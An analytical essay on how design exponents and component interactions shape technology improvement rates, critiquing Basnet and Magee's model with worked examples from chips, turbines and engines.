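When engineers have performance data for many designs, they can estimate the exponent directly, as the slope of a line on a log-log plot. The scatter around the line shows how much of the variation in performance the design parameter doesn't explain. If performance approaches a limit, as in the engine formula, the distance from the limit forms a straight line on the plot, while Q does not. This is because a − Q equals b/s, a power law with an exponent of −1. AI researchers similarly subtract the irreducible part of a model's error before fitting an exponent.

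In *Technological guideposts and innovation avenues* (1985), Sahal studied scaling in aircraft, tractors and computers, work that Basnet and Magee cite as a precedent for using power laws in design. Sahal argues that many innovations come from engineers' efforts to overcome the limits they meet when they change a technology's scale. A larger aircraft, for example, is seldom an exact enlargement of the previous model, because its structure and materials usually have to change for it to fly. An exponent fitted to successive models therefore combines the effect of size with the effect of the inventions that made the size possible.

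In *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), Ganti and Xu, two engineers at the company XgenSilicon, used a program to design a chip for running the language model Llama 3.1 8B, once for each of seven generations of manufacturing process from 28 nm to 3 nm. They then fitted power laws to the results, using the nanometre figure in each generation's name as the design parameter. The exponents were −1.33 for performance, −0.90 for power consumption and 0.75 for chip area.

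Their published line for performance does not match their own data. At 28 nm, it gives about 22,000 billion operations per second, but the design achieves 9,744 billion. Refitting the seven values gives an exponent of about −1.8. The designs for older processes also have much larger chips, so performance per square millimetre is closer to what Basnet and Magee derived. Its exponent is about −2.5.

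Even the corrected figure is weak evidence for the derivation. All seven designs are estimates from an analytical model, and Ganti and Xu say that they need validation in silicon. The model includes assumptions about how clock speed and density change between generations, so the fitted exponent partly reflects those assumptions. For example, maximum clock speed in the model rises from 250 megahertz at 28 nm to 1,000 megahertz at 3 nm, which contributes about −0.67 to the exponent. But Zhang finds that the clock speeds of real processors have risen extremely slowly over the past 15 years. Without the faster clock, the exponent for performance per square millimetre would be about −1.9. Since real features have shrunk by less than the generation names imply, an exponent based on actual dimensions would be steeper.

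### Why fitted exponents go wrong

A narrow range of sizes makes the slope uncertain. Suppose an engineer has ten designs, evenly spaced in size on a logarithmic scale, whose performance scatters by about 20% around the true line. If the largest design is twice the size of the smallest, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.29, and the engineer can barely tell an exponent of 1 from one of 0.5. If the largest is a hundred times the size of the smallest, the standard error falls to 0.04. A wider range also makes it easier to see whether the line bends. The line for the chip designs bends even though they span only a factor of nine. Their performance has an average exponent of −2.1 between 28 and 7 nm and −1.2 between 7 and 3 nm.

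A wide range of sizes has its own drawback, because designs of very different sizes often come from different decades. In Wilson's data, the largest steam turbines in coal-fired power plants grew from at most 10 megawatts in 1910 to 1,400 in 1991, or about 6% a year. Over the same decades, engineers gained better steels and instruments and more experience, which would have improved even a turbine of constant size.

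The resulting bias is easy to calculate. If the design parameter grows at a rate g, and other advances raise performance at a rate u, a line fitted to successive designs has the slope

A + u/g.

If a parameter grows by 6% a year, an unrelated improvement of 2% a year adds 0.33 to the estimated exponent. If the true exponent relative to capacity is also 0.33, the estimate is twice the true value. Sampling more turbines in the same way would not remove this bias.

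A wind turbine that is an exact enlargement of a smaller one needs more material for each watt. The power a rotor captures is proportional to the area it sweeps, which is proportional to D² for a rotor of diameter D, and to the cube of the wind speed. A common approximation is that wind speed rises as the seventh root of height, so if the tower grows in proportion to the rotor, faster wind adds a factor of D^(3/7). The turbine's mass is proportional to D³. Watts per kilogram therefore scale with an exponent of 2 + 0.43 − 3, or −0.57.

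However, manufacturers have not simply enlarged old turbines. Newer blades are longer, but they also have better materials and more slender shapes. If mass rises only as D^2.5 in a sample of successive models, the fitted exponent for watts per kilogram is −0.07, and size appears to have almost no penalty. That figure describes the history of the industry well enough, but an engineer who used it to enlarge a present-day turbine without improving the blades would underestimate its mass. (Manufacturers still have reasons to build larger turbines, since each one needs its own foundation, cables and maintenance visits, whose costs rise less steeply than its output.)

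Wilson discusses two ways to isolate the effect of unit size on cost. Econometric models include other influences on cost as separate variables, and engineering models add up the costs of a plant's components. A third option is to compare designs of different sizes from the same year, when the same materials and knowledge were available for all of them. Even then, a manufacturer may use its best materials only in its largest models.

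Several design parameters may also change together. In Ganti and Xu's designs, the number of processor cores rises from 132 to 1,722 as the process shrinks, and the clock speed quadruples. The fitted exponent combines both changes and would differ if the program had selected fewer cores. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies that improved before anyone sold them and identified three mechanisms of improvement: new materials, process changes, and smaller features. When all three operate together, the exponent from a regression on feature size alone includes gains from the other two.

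This problem is hard to avoid with present-day chips. IEEE's *Exponential Computer-performance Scaling* describes how manufacturers have turned to three-dimensional transistors and to packages that join several smaller chips, because shrinking flat transistors was approaching its physical limits. Stacking can raise the number of transistors per square millimetre without changing their length. A regression on length would then give an extremely steep exponent, or an infinite one if the length did not change.

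### Dennard scaling and changes of regime

An exponent that fits well for decades can also change when a physical condition behind it no longer holds. In the chip derivation, the s⁻¹ term for frequency depended on Dennard scaling, in which designers reduce a transistor's voltage in proportion to its length. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this condition in 1974.

Shrinking a transistor's length and voltage together makes chips faster without making them run hotter. The power a transistor uses is proportional to the product of its capacitance, its switching frequency and the square of its voltage. If length and voltage both shrink in proportion to s, capacitance is proportional to s, frequency to 1/s and the squared voltage to s², so the power per transistor is proportional to s². The number of transistors per unit of area is proportional to 1/s², so the power per unit of area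 stays the same. With each step to 0.7 of the former size, a transistor uses about half as much power and twice as many fit on the chip.

Voltage could not keep falling, because a transistor with a very low operating voltage leaks current even when it is switched off. At constant voltage, capacitance still falls as s and frequency still rises as 1/s, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Each generation fits twice as many transistors into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles and soon exceeds what a cooling system can remove. Zhang dates the failure of Dennard scaling to 2005. Manufacturers largely stopped raising the frequency and used the additional transistors for more processor cores instead.

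If frequency no longer rises, its exponent goes from −1 to 0, and the exponent for computations per second per unit of area goes from −3 to −2. Each shrink to 0.7 times the previous length then multiplies performance per unit of area by 2.04 rather than 2.92. The relative change in the exponent is larger for a program that can use only one core. Zhang's earlier figures gave an exponent of about −1.9, with roughly equal gains from frequency and processor design, so without the gain in frequency it would be about −1.

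Most programs fall between these cases. Zhang notes that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the benefit of additional cores, which is known as Amdahl's law. If 10% of a program's work must run in sequence, eight cores finish the program 4.7 times as fast as one core, and 64 cores only 8.8 times as fast. A chip's exponent therefore depends on the software it runs.

A regression across the break could fit well and still give the wrong exponent. If the data cover equal logarithmic ranges on either side of 2005, and the true exponents are −3 and −2, the fitted exponent is −2.5, which is wrong for both periods. R² would still be 0.99 if there were no other scatter. To find the break, an analyst has to look for a pattern in the residuals or fit the two periods separately.

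Computers as a whole changed even more. *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) recounts that, before microprocessors displaced mainframes and minicomputers in the early 1990s, people argued that larger computers gave more computing power for the money. Grosch's law, a well-known version of this claim, held that a computer's power rose as the square of its price. The post treats these older machines separately from those based on microprocessors, for which the main gains came from smaller components. Sahal's work on computers appeared in 1985, before the displacement was complete, so its results may not apply to today's machines.

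### The choice of design parameter

The value of an exponent also depends on which quantity the researcher chooses as the design parameter. The furnace has A = 1 because s is its length. If its volume V is the parameter instead, then s is the cube root of V, and

Q = s = V^(1/3),

so A is 1/3. With surface area as the parameter, A is 1/2. Nothing about the furnace has changed: doubling its length still doubles the capacity per dollar, and so does multiplying its volume by eight. In general, if the new parameter is proportional to sᵐ, the new exponent is A/m.

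Comparisons between technologies are only meaningful if the researcher chooses the parameters consistently. When both technologies are measured by length, the chip's exponent of −3 is three times the furnace's in absolute value. If the furnace is instead measured by volume, as engineers usually describe vessels, the ratio is nine. If the chip's parameter is then changed to transistors per unit of area, its exponent is 1.5 and the ratio is 4.5. The choice also changes the predicted rate of improvement in any model that assumes, as Basnet and Magee's does, that the same flow of ideas changes every design parameter at the same rate.

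Always using length would resolve the ambiguity for furnaces and chips, but many domains have no obvious length to use. A battery has several lengths, including the thickness of its electrodes and the size of the particles in them, and a change in chemistry can increase the stored energy without altering any of them. For hybrid corn, it is hard to name any length that breeders change to raise the yield.

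## How interactions between components slow improvement

A steep design exponent speeds up improvement only if engineers can change the design parameter, and they can rarely change one part of a product without affecting others. Longer blades let a wind turbine capture more energy, but they also put heavier loads on the hub, gearbox and tower. If strengthening those parts costs more than the extra energy is worth, the longer blades don't improve the turbine. The interaction parameter d is the average number of components that a change to one component affects, counting the changed component itself. If d = 1, engineers can improve each component separately.

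### The design structure matrix

Engineers record these dependencies in a design structure matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each component. The marks in a column show which components are affected when that column's component changes. The diagonal is always full, because changing a component affects its own cost. Here is an invented and much simplified matrix for a cordless drill:

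| | New battery | New motor | New gearbox | New casing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects battery | × | × | | |
| Affects motor | | × | | |
| Affects gearbox | | × | × | |
| Affects casing | × | × | × | × |
| Components affected | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A new motor may draw a different current from the battery, turn the gearbox at a different speed and need more room in the casing, so it affects all four components, while a new casing affects only itself. The drill's interaction parameter is the average of the bottom row, 2.25.

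### A model of trial and error

James McNerney, Doyne Farmer, Sidney Redner and Jessika Trancik built a mathematical model on this matrix in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. In the model, each component has a cost, and the product's cost is the sum of these. Every attempt to improve the product has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Look up in the matrix which components it affects.
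3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise keep the old ones.

Suppose a drill's battery costs $40 and its casing $30. A new battery costs $20 but needs a casing that costs $60. The total rises from $70 to $80, so the attempted improvement fails even though the battery's price has halved.

The simplest case is a single component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its current cost is c, a random draw is cheaper with probability c. A successful draw falls, on average, halfway between 0 and c, so it saves c/2. The expected saving per attempt is the product of the two:

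dc/dt = −c²/2,

where t is the number of attempts. The solution falls as 1/t when t is large. This shortcut gives the right exponent but a cost about twice too high, because it ignores the variation in cost between one run of the model and another. The exact average, starting from a cost of 1, is 1/(1 + t). The expected cost is 0.1 after 9 attempts and 0.01 after 99. Progress slows because, at a cost of 0.01, only one draw in a hundred is an improvement.

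Interactions make success rarer because the new costs of several components must add up to less than their current total, C. If new costs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of this for d components is C^d/d!, as long as C is no more than 1. If every component now costs 0.1, an attempt succeeds one time in 10 when it affects one component, one time in 50 when it affects two, and about one time in 940 when it affects four.

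McNerney and colleagues allow for costs that are not evenly spread by assuming that, for small c, the probability of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, where γ is the difficulty of finding cheaper components. When a component's cost halves, the chance that a new draw will be cheaper falls by half if γ = 1, the evenly spread case, and to a quarter of its previous value if γ = 2.

For d components together, the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd). Each success lowers the cost by an amount proportional to c, so the expected change per attempt is

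dc/dt = −K · c^(γd + 1),

where K is a constant. Dividing both sides by c^(γd + 1) and integrating gives, for large t,

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)).

Cost therefore falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with the exponent 1/(γd).

| γd | Exponent | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Increase in attempts that halves the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 0.50 | 29% | 4-fold |
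| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16% | 16-fold |
| 6 | 0.17 | 11% | 64-fold |

With γd = 3, each doubling of attempts cuts cost by about 20%, a common figure in studies of cost and cumulative production. The agreement is weak evidence for the model, because γd can be chosen to fit the data. A fitted exponent also doesn't determine d, since γ = 1 with d = 3 gives the same curve as γ = 3 with d = 1. McNerney and colleagues consider γ hard to measure independently, and suggest assuming that it is the same for all technologies or that the differences average out. Trancik told MIT News that the method is most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different complexity, such as rival designs of solar cell. Such technologies presumably have similar values of γ too.

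The number of components does not appear in the exponent. A product with more components takes longer to settle into the power law, but then improves as fast as one with fewer components and the same γ and d.

The least realistic assumption is that each draw ignores the current design, since engineers usually modify what they already have. If each attempt instead multiplied the current costs by random factors, the chance of success would not shrink as the product got cheaper, and cost would fall exponentially with the number of attempts rather than as a power law. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that making attempts relative to the current design could change their predictions. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) builds on search models of this kind but points out that they also can't explain why repeated attempts fall into two groups with diverging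 patterns.

### Bottlenecks and jumps

The exponent 1/(γd) holds when every component affects the same number of others. In the drill, that number varies from component to component, and the motor becomes a bottleneck.

The battery can get cheaper when someone changes the battery itself, which affects two components, or the motor, which affects four. Attempts that affect two components succeed far more often, so they determine how fast the battery improves. The motor gets cheaper only when someone changes the motor itself, which affects all four components.

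In the long run, a product improves only as fast as its slowest-improving component. McNerney and colleagues therefore replace d with the design complexity d*. For each component, they consider every change that affects it and find the smallest number of components that any one of these changes affects. d* is the largest of these minimums. The minimums for the battery, motor, gearbox and casing are 2, 4, 2 and 1, so d* is 4. With γ = 1, each doubling of attempts cuts the drill's cost by 16%. Using the average of 2.25 instead would give 27%.

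If the manufacturer standardised the motor's shaft and mounting so that a new motor affected only itself and the battery, d* would drop from 4 to 2, and each doubling of attempts would cut costs by 29%. The average number of affected components would fall only from 2.25 to 1.75, so the average can greatly understate the benefit of removing a bottleneck.

Bottlenecks also explain why some designs improve in jumps. After t attempts, the cost of the drill's motor falls as t^(−1/4) and the battery's as t^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, 10,000 attempts reduce the motor's cost to a tenth and the battery's to a hundredth. By then, the motor accounts for most of the drill's cost. Most attempts make little difference, but the rare successful change to the motor cuts the total sharply.

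McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components each, 50,000 times per design. Costs fell fairly steadily in the design where four components tied for slowest to improve, because the sudden drops in their costs averaged out. In the design with a single slowest component, costs fell in irregular steps, and their path could differ greatly between runs. For a real technology of this kind, a rate of improvement estimated from a short series would depend heavily on whether the series included a sudden drop.

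### Why chips are easier to decouple than engines

Engineers are not entirely free to choose the matrix, which the model takes as given. Whitney (2002), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, argues that physics makes it much easier to keep components separate in products that process information than in products that process power.

By his figures, about 300 people could design a microprocessor with 3 million parts and bring it to full production in three years, which is 900 person-years. An aeroplane with 3 million parts might take 5,000 people five years, or 25,000 person-years. Even a car, with only about 10,000 parts, took 3,000 to 6,000 person-years. This fits the model's result that the number of parts matters less than the connections between them, though design effort is not a rate of improvement.

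One reason for the difference is that unwanted effects in a digital circuit are weak enough to block. A circuit that represents 0 and 1 as 0 and 5 volts can read anything up to 0.5 volts as 0, so a small disturbance disappears at the next component. In a machine, the most dangerous side effects, such as vibration, carry about as much power as the machine's main function. Whitney notes that the rotor of a jet engine must be balanced to within about a hundredth of a percent or it will explode.

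Components that transfer power also change each other's behaviour. Engineers describe this with impedance, which in a circuit is the ratio of voltage to current. A source delivers the most power when its impedance matches that of the component it drives, but chip designers make the impedances differ by a factor of a million or more. With a mismatch of a million, only about four millionths of the available power gets through. This is acceptable in a chip because the next component needs only the signal. The mismatch also makes a component behave the same whatever it is connected to, so designers can test it once, put it in a library and reuse it millions of times. A turbine and a propeller can't be mismatched this way. Whitney estimates that the turbine would have to be the size of a house and the propeller the size of a small cooling fan.

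Mechanical parts also tend to do several jobs at once. The casing of a car's automatic transmission carries loads, holds oil, reduces noise and keeps the gears in position. Using a separate part for each job would reduce the interactions but make the car too heavy or bulky. *Tradeoff between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products* (Hölttä, Suh and de Weck, 2005) likewise finds that the need for light weight, tight packaging or low power consumption can prevent a fully modular design.

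The contrast is less sharp for today's chips. Whitney himself warned that packing components closely, especially those that give off a lot of heat, creates problems that designers can find only by checking the whole system. *Silicon Meets Reality*, by the chip-design software company Synopsys, describes how the power supply now affects signal timing, so engineers have to consider the chip, its package and the circuit board together. If these interactions have raised d* for chips, the model implies that each doubling of effort now yields less than it used to, even with the same design exponent.

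### Counting interactions in patents

Basnet and Magee adapted the trial-and-error model to explain yearly rates of improvement. They treat each new technical idea as an attempt and, in effect, set γ to 1. The number of ideas a domain absorbs then grows as the number of available ideas to the power 1/d. If the common pool of ideas grows at a rate of 0.12 a year, a domain with d = 3 absorbs ideas at a rate of only 0.04 a year. The domain's design exponent acts on this slower growth, however steep the exponent is. Other things being equal, the rate of improvement should be inversely proportional to d.

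The most direct test would compare the design structure matrices of many technologies, but compiling one requires interviews with the engineers who worked on each part of a product. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, knew of only one matrix for a domain with a measured rate of improvement. They therefore estimated interactions by counting words in patents, where inventors often describe the problems their inventions solve.

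To find suitable words, two readers went through 60 patents on batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar panels and CT scanners. They looked for descriptions of three kinds of interaction: conflicts between a product's functions, effects of one component on another or on the system, and harmful side effects. In one patent, for example, a capacitor needs a seal to "prevent" liquid from leaking and damaging neighbouring electronics.

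The readers found 30 candidate words. After checking them in 430 more patents, the researchers kept those that were common, general and usually a sign of an interaction. They dropped "corrosion" because it was too specific to certain domains, "problem" because it indicated an interaction only 58% of the time, and "parasitic" because it never appeared in 12 of the domains, although it was accurate 97% of the time. The final six were prevent, undesirable, requirement, fail, disadvantage and overcome, including related forms such as "failure".

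They then counted these words in the titles, abstracts, background sections and summaries of about 100 highly cited patents from each of 27 domains, and divided by the total number of words. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of this keyword count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), which corresponds to about 31% of the variance in rates. The rank correlation was 0.63. In 20 random groups of 14 domains, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, so one or two unusual domains are unlikely to have produced the result. But with only 27 domains, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.56 correlation is wide, from about 0.23 to 0.77, or from 5% to 60% of the variance.

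| Domain | Keywords per 100,000 words | Rate r |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 270 | 0.12 |
| Milling machines | 213 | 0.03 |
| Electric motors | 200 | 0.03 |
| Combustion engines | 169 | 0.06 |
| Integrated circuits | 156 | 0.36 |
| Wind turbines | 131 | 0.09 |
| Optical telecommunication | 121 | 0.65 |
| Superconductors | 110 | 0.10 |
| CT scanners | 91 | 0.37 |

Much of the correlation comes from the gap between the fast domains, mostly information technologies, and the slow ones. The 12 fast domains average 118 keywords per 100,000 words, and the 15 slow ones average 174. Within the groups, the correlation is 0.42 among the slow domains and −0.30 among the fast ones, and with so few domains neither is distinguishable from zero. Much of the result could therefore be explained by some other difference between information and energy technologies, such as the design exponent, which is steeper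 for chips than for furnaces.

False positives are a smaller concern. In the patents that the two readers checked, the share of uses that indicated an interaction ranged from 72% for "fail" to 98% for "overcome". If these figures hold in all 27 domains, about 18% of the words counted have nothing to do with interactions. The error rate also varies by domain. "Fail" was accurate 92% of the time in battery patents but only 50% of the time in CT scanner patents. Correcting for this would widen the gap between those two domains, which would slightly strengthen the case for the model. It is unknown how many interactions the count misses because inventors described them in other words.

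It is less clear that the count measures d. The parameter d is the number of components a change affects, but Basnet and Magee also include side effects and conflicts between functions. Of 42 largely random examples they give, 22 describe side effects, 15 describe conflicts between functions, and only 2 describe one component affecting another or the system. The other 3 describe no interaction. Word choice also depends on what worries inventors in a field. More than a quarter of the keywords in the aircraft patents are forms of "fail", perhaps because failure in an aircraft is dangerous.

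The figures for chips are another reason for doubt. Integrated circuits have a higher keyword count than wind turbines, although Whitney's argument implies that chips should have far fewer interactions. This is probably because many chip patents concern transistors and manufacturing processes, which Whitney describes as full of difficult chemical, thermal and mechanical problems. The independence he attributes to chips begins only once tested components are in the library. Circuit design could therefore have a low d even though chip patents have a high keyword count.

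Even if the word counts ranked domains perfectly by d, they would not give its value, since a count of 150 could correspond to a d of 2 or of 20. Basnet and Magee assume that the count is proportional to d, which implies that d varies only threefold between domains, while rates of improvement vary about twentyfold. But if every domain's patents contained, say, 80 of these words per 100,000 for reasons unrelated to d, the same data would imply that d varies seventeenfold.

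The correlation also depends on leaving out genome sequencing, and would fall to 0.43 if that domain were included. Basnet and Magee excluded it for a sound reason, which is that its patents contain long chemical formulas that add to the word count but contain no keywords. Causation could also run the other way. In a mature field that improves slowly, inventors may spend more time fixing known defects and so write more about preventing and overcoming them. Basnet and Magee conclude that their study "empirically demonstrates" that interactions slow improvement, but the correlation, though consistent with that explanation, does not rule out the others.

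### Later evidence

Later evidence on complexity and cost is mixed. In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt attribute the faster fall in the cost of some clean energy technologies to simpler designs and less need for customisation. This agrees with the model, although customisation may slow progress for reasons unrelated to interactions, such as giving manufacturers fewer chances to repeat the same task.

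*How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) reports the opposite pattern within lithium-ion batteries. Costs tended to fall faster with experience for complex processes, such as making cathode materials and assembling cells, than for simple ones, such as making metal foil. The paper leaves a clearer definition of complexity to future work, but suggests it may correspond to the number of settings a manufacturer has to control. This measure is more like the number of components than d, because a process can have many settings that barely affect each other. The finding therefore shows that a technology that looks complicated will not necessarily improve slowly, but it does not directly contradict the model.

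Studies of innovation often use "complexity" in yet another sense. *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies* explains that these studies treat a technology as a network of combined pieces of knowledge. A car, for example, combines ideas from the bicycle, the horse carriage and the engine. A measure based on such networks would not test the effect of d either.

A closer test, proposed by McNerney and colleagues, would follow one technology over time, calculate d* from its successive design matrices, and check whether the exponent changes when d* does. This would avoid comparing motors with memory chips, though γ might still change as the technology matured. Koen Frenken, an innovation economist, told MIT News that a laboratory experiment could have people solve problems of different complexity. The experimenter could then vary d while keeping everything else the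 same, which isn't possible with existing technologies.

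## From design exponent to rate of improvement

Basnet and Magee's model combines the design exponent A and the interaction parameter d in one equation for the rate of improvement:

r = |A| · k / d.

Here k is the idea growth rate, the rate at which a common pool of technical ideas grows, and it is the same for every domain. The bars around A remove its sign. The equation rests on four assumptions:

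1. New ideas come from combining old ones, so the pool grows exponentially at the rate k.
2. The number of ideas that a domain absorbs grows as the size of the pool to the power 1/d.
3. Each 1% increase in absorbed ideas changes the design parameter s by 1%.
4. Performance is proportional to s^A.

Each assumption relates the growth rate of one quantity to the growth rate of the next. If the pool grows at 0.118 a year, a domain with d = 2 absorbs ideas at half that rate, 0.059. Its design parameter also changes at 0.059, and with an exponent of 3 the domain improves at 3 × 0.059 = 0.177, or 19% a year.

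Because k is the same in every domain, it cancels out of the ratio of two domains' rates of improvement. If two domains have the same d but one has twice the exponent, that one should improve at twice the rate, however fast ideas accumulate.

### How the pool of ideas grows

An "idea" in this model is a piece of design know-how rather than a scientific fact. For example, using a glass fibre to guide light is an idea. It relies on the fact that light inside a dense material reflects completely off the surface if it strikes at a shallow enough angle. Inventors can borrow ideas from distant fields, as the Wright brothers did when they worked out how to control an aeroplane. They compared flying to cycling, where the rider has to balance actively, and saw that birds control their roll with their wing tips.

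In Basnet and Magee's simulation, each existing idea takes part in one attempted combination a year, on average. A pool of N ideas therefore makes N/2 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, the pool gains PN/2 ideas and grows by a factor of 1 + P/2. The growth rate is

k = ln(1 + P/2).

For P = 0.25, k is 0.118 and the pool doubles every 5.9 years. A simulation that started with 10 ideas gave 0.116.

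The value of 0.118 for k is an illustration, not an estimate of how fast real ideas accumulate. Nobody has measured P, and the length of a round is arbitrary. With two rounds a year instead of one, k would be 0.236.

The pool grows exponentially only if inventors make more attempts as it gets larger, from 5 a year with 10 ideas to 5,000 a year with 10,000. If inventors made only 5 attempts every year, the pool would grow from 10 ideas to about 73 in fifty years, instead of about 3,600, and its growth would have slowed to 1.7% a year by then. Basnet and Magee defend the assumption of increasing attempts by pointing to the roughly exponential growth in patents, research spending and the number of graduate engineers. That growth makes the assumption reasonable for the past, but the model gives no reason to expect exponential improvement once effort stops growing.

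Two studies they cite found that the number of US patents grew more slowly after 1870 than before. If patents track the pool, k fell at about that time, and improvement should have slowed in every technology at once. Lienhard found instead that individual technologies kept a steady rate and that later technologies improved faster. The model could fit both findings only if later technologies had steeper exponents or fewer interactions, and the older ones had changed just enough to offset the fall in k.

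### The ceiling on combinations

Basnet and Magee consider it unrealistic that inventors could expand the pool of ideas without limit by recombining the same few, so they let a new idea contain each basic idea at most once. A basic idea is one that first puts a natural effect to practical use. Three basic ideas, a, b and c, then give at most seven ideas: a, b, c, ab, ac, bc and abc. With n basic ideas the maximum is 2ⁿ − 1, which is 31 for five basic ideas, 1,023 for ten and just over a million for twenty. A pool that starts with ten basic ideas and grows at 0.118 a year would reach its maximum in about 39 years if it did not slow down first.

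New science raises the ceiling by adding basic ideas to the pool. The simulation includes ten scientific fields, each with a score for how much it can explain. Two fields combine to produce a new theory with a random score between zero and the sum of theirs, and the new theory replaces the weaker of the two if it scores higher. A new basic idea enters the pool whenever the total score has grown by a chosen factor R since the last one. Science also depends on technology, because scientists need instruments, so the simulation caps the total score at a fixed multiple of the number of ideas in the pool.

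Basnet and Magee ran the simulation with three starting numbers of basic ideas and three values of R, keeping P at 0.25. A higher R means science supplies basic ideas less often. The table gives the resulting values of k.

| Basic ideas at the start | R = 1.5 | R = 3 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.117 |
| 20 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 |

Seven of the nine results are close to the 0.118 from the formula. In the other two, the pool repeatedly reached its ceiling and stalled until another basic idea came from science. Basnet and Magee compare this to the slow and halting progress of technology before the late eighteenth century, though they acknowledge there is no independent way to find out how many basic ideas existed at the start.

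A large initial stock of basic ideas can only delay the ceiling, although the table seems to suggest that it makes new science unnecessary. Each new basic idea roughly doubles the ceiling, while the pool doubles every 5.9 years. If science supplies basic ideas less often than that, the pool will eventually stall whether it started with 5 of them or 20. The result of 0.055, for example, corresponds to one basic idea every 12.6 years. The pools that started with 10 or 20 basic ideas at the same R would presumably slow to about the same rate if the simulation ran long enough. In the long run, therefore, the pace of science can determine k, and P matters only when basic ideas arrive quickly enough.

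Basnet and Magee say that the details of this exchange between science and technology can't be tested, but that other versions give similar results. One such version adds a basic idea each time the total score rises by a fixed amount, rather than by a fixed ratio. This is a fair defence for comparisons between domains, since k cancels from them. It is weaker for the claim that improvement is exponential, because exponential improvement needs a steady supply of both effort and basic ideas.

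### What a domain absorbs

Basnet and Magee take the factor 1/d from the trial-and-error model, counting each idea in the pool as one attempt and setting γ, the difficulty of finding cheaper components, to 1. That model describes cost, so they invert cost to get performance. They then replace performance with the number of ideas the domain has successfully absorbed, because the domain's performance comes from those ideas.

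The substitution changes the result because performance and the number of successes grow very differently. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* explains that cost falls exponentially with the number of successes, but each success takes exponentially longer to find than the last. The number of successes therefore grows only as the logarithm of the number of attempts.

The simplest case is a single component whose new costs are drawn at random. An attempt succeeds only if it beats every earlier one. The first attempt succeeds for certain, the second with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. After 1,000 attempts, the expected number of successes is

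1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 = 7.5,

and after a million attempts it is 14.4. In Basnet and Magee's equation with d = 1, the number of successes instead grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so it would rise a thousandfold between those two points rather than roughly double.

Interactions reduce the proportional gain from each success, but they don't reduce the expected number of successes if every attempt redraws all of a product's components. The tenth attempt then has a 1/10 chance of being the best so far, whether the product has one component or six. Interactions make success rarer at a given cost, but after a given number of attempts, a product with more interactions also has a higher cost, which is easier to beat, so the two effects cancel.

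The model's main result would therefore not hold if the count of absorbed ideas were taken literally. If the pool grows exponentially, its logarithm grows by a constant amount each year, and so does the number of successes. The design parameter would change in proportion to that number, so performance would grow as a power of time instead of exponentially.

A more charitable reading is that "absorbed ideas" is an index of how far ideas have changed the design, rather than a count. Growth is still exponential, but the exponent A has no clear role. In the trial-and-error model, engineers accept a change if it lowers the total cost, so the factor 1/d already describes the improvement in performance. The rate of improvement would then be k/d, which doesn't include A.

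### How the exponent could enter the equation

The design exponent can still affect the rate through γ, which Basnet and Magee set to 1. Suppose a technology improves as its design parameter s shrinks, and engineers search for better values of s in each component. The cost of a component is proportional to s^|A|, and the chance of finding a value below s is proportional to s^η, where η measures how difficult it is to find better values.

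For a component to cost less than c, its design parameter must be below a value proportional to c^(1/|A|). The chance of finding one is therefore proportional to c^(η/|A|). By the definition of γ, this means that γ = η/|A|, and the rate of improvement is

r = |A| · k / (η · d).

With η = 1, this is Basnet and Magee's equation. The same argument applies to technologies that improve as s grows, with 1/s in place of s. A larger exponent speeds up improvement because it makes cheaper components easier to find. With an exponent of 3, engineers can halve a component's cost by reducing s by 21%, but with an exponent of 1 they have to halve s.

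Keeping η also removes an ambiguity in Basnet and Magee's assumption that each 1% increase in absorbed ideas changes the design parameter, s, by 1%. They introduce it as "an abstraction" and offer no evidence for it. The assumption can't be true of both a furnace's length and its volume, because a 1% increase in length raises the volume by about 3%. The predicted rate of improvement therefore depends on which of the two is used as s. With k = 0.118 and d = 2, it is 6.1% a year if s is the length (A = 1) and 2.0% if s is the volume (A = 1/3).

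The equation with η gives the same answer whether the design parameter is a length or a volume, because switching from length to volume divides both A and η by three and leaves their ratio unchanged. But only this ratio, which equals 1/γ, affects the rate, so a test of the exponent alone has to assume that η is the same for every domain, at least when the design parameter is always a length. There is little reason to expect this. Printing a transistor 10% narrower and building a furnace 10% wider are very different problems, and one may be much harder than the other.

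### Whether the design parameter changes fast enough

If performance follows s^A and nothing else changes, the design parameter must change at a rate of r/|A| a year. This can be checked for one domain at a time, without knowing k, d or η.

Chips pass the check. Triulzi and Magee's rate for microprocessors is 0.363. With an exponent of −3, that rate requires features to shrink by about 11% a year, and in the late 1990s they shrank by about 16%. Shrinking features could therefore account for all of the measured improvement.

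Most of the improvement in combustion engines must have come from something other than size, presumably better materials, fuels and combustion. Their rate of 0.057 covers the years from 1896 to 2002, so power per kilogram rose about 420-fold along the fitted trend. If the exponent is 1 and size is the cause, engines must also have become 420 times longer, and the successor to a half-metre engine would be 210 metres long. Even that wouldn't be enough, because the benefit of size levels off in Basnet and Magee's own formula for engines.

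An analyst could choose another design parameter for engines, such as running speed or compression ratio, but the exponent derived for length would no longer apply. Basnet and Magee recognise that performance depends on several parameters and use only one for simplicity. They defend the power law as the most common form for such relationships, with decent empirical support, but note that it is only an approximation for engines. Using one parameter is reasonable for chips, where feature size dominated for decades, but it leaves out most of the changes that improved engines.

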